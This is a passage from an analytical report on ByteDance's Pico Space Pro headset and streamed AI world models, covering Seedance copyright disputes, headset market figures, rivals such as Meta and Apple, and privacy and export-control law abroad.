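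Lignel reports that Pico Story's film conversion lets users appear in a scene alongside film stars, and that Pico hasn't explained how it licenses this. ByteDance has good reason to be careful, because Seedance has already caused a serious dispute with Hollywood.

When Seedance 2.0 came out in February 2026, users quickly posted lifelike scenes with famous actors, including one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses, SpaceDaily reports. The studios objected to the scenes and to how ByteDance had trained the model. According to ArcaMax, Warner Bros. called the use of its material in training "a deliberate design choice", and Disney spoke of a "virtual smash-and-grab". On February 20 the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. It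 was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

Relations with the MPA have since improved. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that on August 17 the MPA announced an agreement with ByteDance covering Seedance and the image generator Seedream. MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) describes a framework for stronger safeguards in services including TikTok, its US joint venture, the video editor CapCut and the creation tool Dreamina. MLex does not name Pico, though its list may be incomplete. ByteDance had reportedly built the protections into Seedance 2.5 (PetaPixel, *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights*, 2026).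 Seedance Space builds on that version, so it may have them too.

In a separate case, the US federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled in early October that ByteDance must face a lawsuit claiming it wrongly scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). The plaintiffs include Ted Entertainment, which runs YouTube channels. The ruling doesn't decide whether ByteDance broke the law. Filters that stop a model from generating famous characters would not resolve this complaint, which is about training data. A victory for the plaintiffs could encourage similar claims about Seedance.

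Putting a user into a film scene raises more questions about permission than converting the film to 3D. A conversion that runs on the owner's headset changes how a film looks but adds nothing to the story. A new shot of the owner sharing a table with the star uses the studio's film, the actor's face and perhaps the actor's voice. ByteDance would normally need permission for each. The agreement with the MPA can't provide the actors' permission, because the MPA represents studios. Users might also insert someone else's face without asking.

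On copyright, 李 reports only that the model has a partnership with Volcano Ark, ByteDance's own platform for AI models, and names no studio or actor who has agreed. Pico could avoid most of the legal trouble by offering a fixed list of licensed films and stars, but that list would be much shorter than "classic films" suggests, and Pico would again have to pay for rights. Selling only in China gives it some time to negotiate with Hollywood before the planned launch abroad in 2027, but Chinese law also protects people's likenesses.

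Rights would be harder to enforce in the interactive worlds that Bloomberg described. Software can check a finished Pico Story clip before anyone sees it, but a live model running at 20 frames per second would have to catch a forbidden face within a twentieth of a second or delay the picture. A user could also build up a famous scene through a series of requests that each look harmless.

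## Meta, Apple and the market for headsets

ByteDance wants to expand in a small and shrinking market. Manufacturers shipped 548,000 virtual- and mixed-reality headsets worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, 23.3 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). Meta made most of them, and it has told investors it will slow its investment in virtual reality. That makes it somewhat easier for ByteDance to compete, but it also suggests that weak demand is a bigger obstacle than competition.

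### How many headsets people buy

IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* gives each company's share of mixed-reality headsets, the category that includes the Quest 3, the Vision Pro and Pico's headsets. These shares and the totals TechNode reports together imply roughly the following numbers.

| Company | Share of mixed-reality headsets | Approximate shipments, April to June 2026 |
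|---|---|---|
| Meta | 89.6% | 465,000 |
| ByteDance (Pico) | 6.8% | 35,000 |
| Apple | 2.6% | 13,500 |
| Others | 1.0% | 5,000 |

ByteDance is second, but Meta ships 13 headsets for every one of Pico's. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) gives Pico 6 percent of a wider market that includes glasses with displays. If Counterpoint counted as many devices as IDC, Pico's share would be about 63,000 devices, so its true shipments are uncertain by almost a factor of two. Pico's shipments were also falling before the Space Pro came out. IDC analysts Ubrani and Llamas (2026) report that ByteDance shipped 30.5 percent fewer devices in 2025 than in 2024.

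Research firms agree that headset sales are falling but disagree about the wider market. IDC found that shipments of all augmented- and virtual-reality devices rose by 5.1 percent in the second quarter, because light glasses with displays sold much better than a year before. Omdia's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in 1H26* (2026) reports that shipments fell by 38.7 percent in the first half of the year, to 1.9 million, even though it also counts glasses. IDC's figures work out to about 2.4 million for the same six months, so the two firms probably count different products.

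Counterpoint attributes some of the decline to Meta's price increase in April. IDC adds that inflation made Americans more careful about expensive purchases. Shipments of headsets and display glasses fell by 24.1 percent in the United States but rose by 85.8 percent in China, to 279,000. Chinese shipments of the light glasses grew by 123 percent, so much of the increase came from a different product than Pico's headsets.

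No research firm seems to have published shipments for the third quarter yet. IDC had forecast a rise of 1.1 percent for headsets and display glasses together, and a fall of 27.2 percent in mixed-reality headsets for the whole year. After that it expects mixed-reality shipments to grow by an average of 34.7 percent a year until 2030, when they would be about 3.3 times as high as in 2026. This growth presumably depends on lighter headsets that don't exist yet or have only just come out, and the forecast deserves some caution after such a poor year.

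Most of the growth so far is in glasses that have speakers and cameras but no display, so they can't show generated worlds. People bought about 2.5 million pairs in the second quarter, more than four for every headset.

#### Pico's customers

Pico's two million individual users look respectable beside these numbers, but most must have bought their headsets years ago, since Pico would need 14 years to ship two million at 35,000 a quarter. The company hasn't said how many still use their headsets, but its earlier trouble keeping buyers suggests that the number is much lower.

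Businesses may be the better customers for now. Counterpoint describes their demand as resilient because companies and governments care less about price than consumers do. It also expects demand from robotics to grow this year, particularly in China, where operators wear headsets to control robots remotely and to record movements that the robots learn from. Pico, which has 13,000 business customers and works with robotics companies, fits this market well. But steering a robot requires a fast camera view of a real place, and a generated world doesn't help with that.

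Even a very successful Space Pro would hardly affect ByteDance's finances. If every headset Pico ships in a year were a Space Pro sold at the regular price, sales would come to about $340 million before costs, or less than 1 percent of ByteDance's current annual profit. The headset makes sense for ByteDance only as an investment in something larger.

### Meta slows down

Reality Labs, Meta's division for headsets and smart glasses, had revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, 6 percent less than a year earlier. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that Quest sales fell and that growth in AI glasses made up for only part of the drop. The division lost $4.13 billion that quarter, about nine times its revenue. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put its total losses at nearly $88 billion by the middle of the year,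 and the third-quarter loss brings that to about $92 billion. These losses include the smart glasses, so they overstate what Meta has spent on virtual reality.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors on October 21 that the company would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs" in virtual reality. He wants to put AI first. Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. It has not announced a successor to the Quest 3 or Quest 3S, and GamesRadar+ does not expect one soon (*Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*).

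Meta announced its next headset, the Meta VR Glasses, in September and plans to release it in spring 2027 for $1,299.99. Like Pico, Meta has moved the processor and battery into a separate box on a cable. The part worn on the head weighs about 100 grams, a fifth of the Quest 3's weight, according to *Meta's new featherweight VR Glasses take a swing at Apple Vision Pro* (Mehta, 2026). The headset has micro-OLED displays, like the Space Pro, and Meta advertises it more for films, live sport and office work than for games.

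| Headset | Price | On sale |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest 3S | from $350 | Yes |
| Meta Quest 3 | $600 | Yes |
| Meta VR Glasses | $1,300 | Spring 2027 |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | $1,800 | Yes |
| Pico Space Pro | about $2,400 | China; elsewhere in 2027 |
| Apple Vision Pro | from $3,700 | Yes |

The Space Pro's price includes Chinese value-added tax, as Hayden points out, while American prices leave out sales tax. Without the 13 percent tax, the Space Pro costs about $2,120. That is still 60 percent more than Meta's glasses, which will probably reach European shops around the same time.

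For the difference in price, buyers will get a wider field of view and a sharper picture, according to Skarredghost. The Space Pro averages 40 pixels per degree, while Meta's glasses reach 37. That gap would be hard to see, however, and the Space Pro weighs more than twice as much on the head. Someone who mainly wants to watch films on a plane would probably choose Meta's glasses.

Meta's slower pace could still help ByteDance. Unless Meta changes its plans, the market leader won't release a cheap new gaming headset for some time. ByteDance could sell a simple headset to people who want one, but the Space Pro is not a simple headset.

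### Apple, Samsung and Google

The Vision Pro remains a niche product. Apple shipped around 13,500 in the second quarter, worth roughly $50 million at the US starting price. 钛媒体 writes that Apple released a routine update and then reportedly paused a major redesign. Bloomberg had reported in October 2025 that Apple was moving staff from a lighter headset to smart glasses. Apple hasn't confirmed either account and still sells the current model.

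The pause leaves the Space Pro competing with a design from 2023. The Space Pro weighs less than half as much as the Vision Pro and costs about a third less. Apple's weak sales are a poor guide to how well the Space Pro will sell, because Pico has corrected many of the Vision Pro's faults and nobody knows how many more people would have bought a lighter version.

Samsung's Galaxy XR is closer to the Space Pro in price and runs Android XR, Google's operating system for headsets and glasses. Google, Samsung's partner, is also the company ByteDance measures its world model against. Besides Android XR, Google has a leading world model in Genie 4, its own AI chips, and data centres in many of the countries where Samsung sells. It doesn't need to build its own devices, because other manufacturers can use Android XR. IDC expects one such product, XREAL's Aura glasses, to be among the devices that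 lift the market in 2027.

Neither Google nor Samsung appears to have announced a version of Genie for the headset. They would face the same problems as ByteDance with delay, stereoscopic images and server costs, but Google could start with more of the necessary parts than any other company.

### The plan's own terms

The rivals also have the models, cloud capacity and distribution that Constantin counted as ByteDance's strengths, though in different proportions.

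Google is ahead of ByteDance in the generated worlds it has released. Meta has concentrated on scenes built from three-dimensional objects. In November 2025 its researchers presented WorldGen, which turns a sentence into a scene of triangle meshes that a person can walk through. Meta's Hyperscape software makes a splat copy of a real room from a scan with a Quest. Apple's headset can add depth to an ordinary photograph so that the viewer can lean to look slightly around the objects in it. The results from Meta and Apple don't change frame by frame in response to the user, so neither company has publicly shown a direct equivalent of the model in Bloomberg's report.

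A headset maker doesn't have to build its own world model. Apple agreed in January 2026 to base its next AI models on Google's Gemini, and it could license a world model in the same way. Meta could adapt a published system such as Matrix-Game 4.0.

ByteDance has no visible lead in streaming to headsets. Early versions of Hyperscape rendered copies of real rooms on Meta's servers and streamed them to the Quest. Haddick (2026) reports in *Meta Promises Lightweight VR Multimedia Headset, Launching in Spring 2027* that the VR Glasses will offer Microsoft's Xbox Cloud Gaming. The games will presumably appear on a flat virtual screen. In 2024, Nvidia announced software that streams detailed industrial models from its servers to the Vision Pro. Game engines or similar software produce all of these images, but much of the work of encoding, sending and correcting a frame is the same when an AI model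 generates it.

**Computing capacity.** Meta plans capital spending of $135 to $145 billion in 2026, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). That is more than four times ByteDance's roughly $30 billion. Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone, and it can buy Nvidia's newest chips without an export licence. As at ByteDance, other AI projects will use most of this capacity. But offering generated worlds to two million people for an hour a day, as a flat 720p stream, would cost Meta $2.7 billion a year, which is less than the $3 to $4 billion by which it plans to reduce Reality Labs' loss in 2027.

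More than 3.6 billion people use one of Meta's apps every day, and Meta has by far the most headsets in use. It can advertise a Quest on Instagram to Americans who can then buy one, which ByteDance can't do with Pico on TikTok. ByteDance has the advantage in China, where its app Douyin reaches much of the population, Meta doesn't sell the Quest, and the government blocks Google's services. Of ByteDance's large foreign rivals, only Apple sells a headset there.

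### Whether a lead would last

Even if ByteDance released a better interactive model than anyone else, its advantage in headsets would depend on whether other companies could stream something similar to the headsets people already own. Published evidence suggests they could. Xie and colleagues have already streamed generated video to an ordinary Quest 3. The headset already tracks the head, decodes video and corrects frames, and its processor is more powerful than the job requires.

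The reasoning behind ByteDance's plan therefore also works in Meta's favour. The less a headset has to do, the less it matters which one a person buys, and the company with the most headsets in use gets the largest audience for a new AI model on the first day. Meta could reach that audience without selling new hardware, while ByteDance would have to persuade people to buy a Pico.

Any lead ByteDance gained in the model itself might last only months. Google went from Genie 3 to Genie 4 in less than 15 months, and the open systems improved faster. ByteDance started late and would need to keep releasing new models to stay ahead, as it has tried to do with Seedance.

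Eye tracking is one advantage that would be harder to copy. Concentrating detail where the wearer looks could cut the number of pixels a server has to generate by a factor of about seven on the Space Pro, but the Quest 3 and 3S have no cameras for tracking the eyes. Apple's headset has eye tracking, but for privacy reasons Apple doesn't tell other companies' apps where the wearer is looking. ByteDance controls the sensors, the operating system and the model, so it could send the gaze reading straight to its server. The saving would be much smaller on a Quest 3S, whose displays have only a quarter as many pixels as the Space Pro's. To offer this advantage in a cheap headset, ByteDance would have to pay for extra cameras. The Space Pro has four just for the eyes.

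A small audience also limits what ByteDance would have to spend. It could offer an expensive early service to a few thousand Space Pro owners, learn what they do with it, and wait for costs to fall. At late-2026 prices, Meta would pay $27 billion a year to give 20 million people an hour a day in a flat generated world, more than all of Reality Labs now loses. But Meta could limit its own service to paying customers, so ByteDance's advantage is modest.

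ByteDance's home market is probably its strongest protection. Meta and Google can't easily enter China, even with a better model. Chinese rivals can compete there, and several, including Tencent and AIsphere (爱诗科技), have world models, but none has a headset business as established as ByteDance's Pico. They would need ByteDance's permission to put their models on Pico headsets.

ByteDance might also do better by offering its model on all headsets. Meta ships far more headsets than Pico, so a Quest app could reach a larger audience than a Pico exclusive, and ByteDance already sells Seedance to customers who have never used a Pico. But Meta controls the Quest's app store and would have little reason to help a rival, and U.S. law is also an obstacle.

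### Selling abroad

Pico usually sells in 14 European countries, including Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain, and in China, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Hayden writes that it is still unclear which of these countries will get the Space Pro in 2027. Skarredghost expects the launch abroad early that year. Japan is a likely choice because the headset appeared in regulatory filings there in October. Its certification in the United States meets one requirement for selling it there, but doesn't show that Pico intends to do so.

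钛媒体 says room scanning, eye tracking and live recognition of the surroundings are the features most likely to cause problems under privacy law. Pico's managers told reporters they would adapt to each country's rules but gave no details.

Streaming a generated world makes the question harder, because the headset has to send a server information that an ordinary headset can process on the device. The server always needs the position of the wearer's head, and usually hand movements or voice. It needs gaze data only if it varies the sharpness of the picture according to where the wearer looks. If the generated world hides the room completely, the server doesn't need a scan of the room, because the headset can use the scan by itself to stop the wearer from walking into a table. But if a generated character sits on the wearer's real sofa, the server needs the sofa's location. The Doubao assistant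 uses the headset's cameras and probably sends at least some of the pictures to a server.

Head and hand movements can identify people. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained software on five minutes of movement from each of more than 50,000 players of a virtual-reality game. The software could then identify a player from 100 seconds of new movement with 94 percent accuracy.

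#### The United States

ByteDance's most serious American obstacle is the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Congress passed in 2024 to make the company give up control of TikTok's US business. The act names ByteDance and its subsidiaries, and its definition of an application includes an "augmented or immersive technology application". It bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating such applications in the United States.

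This law would cover a streamed world if ByteDance offered it through an app, whether on a Pico or a Quest. An American company that rented servers to ByteDance to run that world would also take a legal risk. The joint venture that now runs TikTok in the United States doesn't obviously solve the problem for Pico. The government postponed enforcement against TikTok several times, so it is hard to predict how it would treat a headset with a few thousand users.

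A separate Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts transactions that give Chinese-owned companies access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. For biometric identifiers and precise locations, "large" means data on more than 1,000 people or devices. The rule mainly covers data that one company passes to another, so it would probably not apply if a headset sent its readings directly to ByteDance. It probably would apply if an American subsidiary collected the readings and engineers in Beijing could see them. The subsidiary would then have to meet strict security requirements or keep the engineers out.

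The legal risk also depends heavily on what ByteDance did with the data. The rule covers biometric data when a company uses it to recognise people, as in an iris scan for signing in. Deleting head positions once a server has used them to generate a frame would be much safer legally than storing a history of how each customer moves.

#### Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so it would apply to a streamed world wherever the servers were. Britain and Switzerland have similar laws. Head movements, gaze and room scans count as personal data if ByteDance can connect them to a customer's account. ByteDance would need a legal basis for using this data, could collect only what the service requires, and would have to tell customers how it used the data.

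Eye-tracking data could reveal a wearer's health or sexual orientation if ByteDance stored and analysed it. The GDPR sets stricter conditions for data that reveals either, and for biometric data used to identify someone. ByteDance would find it very hard to justify using eye tracking to choose advertisements without the wearer's explicit consent, but easier to justify using it only to decide which part of the next frame to sharpen.

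Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined ByteDance's TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected there. TikTok appealed. The data was largely stored on servers outside China, so keeping a headset's data in a European data centre wouldn't be enough if engineers in Beijing could read it.

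ByteDance would need European servers in any case. Frankfurt is about 7,800 kilometres from Beijing, and light in optical fibre takes at least 78 milliseconds for the round trip. The estimated delay of 65 to 110 milliseconds between a movement and the new frame included only 1 to 10 milliseconds for fibre. With 78 milliseconds for fibre instead, the delay would be roughly 140 to 180 milliseconds.

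#### China's draft export controls

China's own rules could make those European servers harder to set up. On October 16, 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. It is unclear whether the final list would include a model like ByteDance's.

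If it did, the location of the servers would decide whether the controls applied. A customer in Germany could use a model running in Beijing without an export licence, but the picture would arrive too late for comfortable play. To fix the delay, ByteDance would have to copy the model to a data centre in Europe, a deployment of the kind the draft covers. It would then need China's approval to export the model, while European regulators checked that no personal data went back. ByteDance could also use Nvidia's newest chips only on servers abroad, so if China refused, it would face higher costs as well as a longer delay. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, even before a final list takes effect, companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

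Among Pico's richer foreign markets, only South Korea and Japan are close enough for ByteDance to try serving them from China. Seoul is about 950 kilometres from Beijing and Tokyo about 2,100, so the distance adds only 10 to 21 milliseconds of delay. ByteDance would still have to comply with both countries' privacy laws.

Finished videos from Seedance Space avoid most of these difficulties, because ByteDance can generate them in China for customers anywhere to download, and the headset doesn't need to transmit the wearer's movements.
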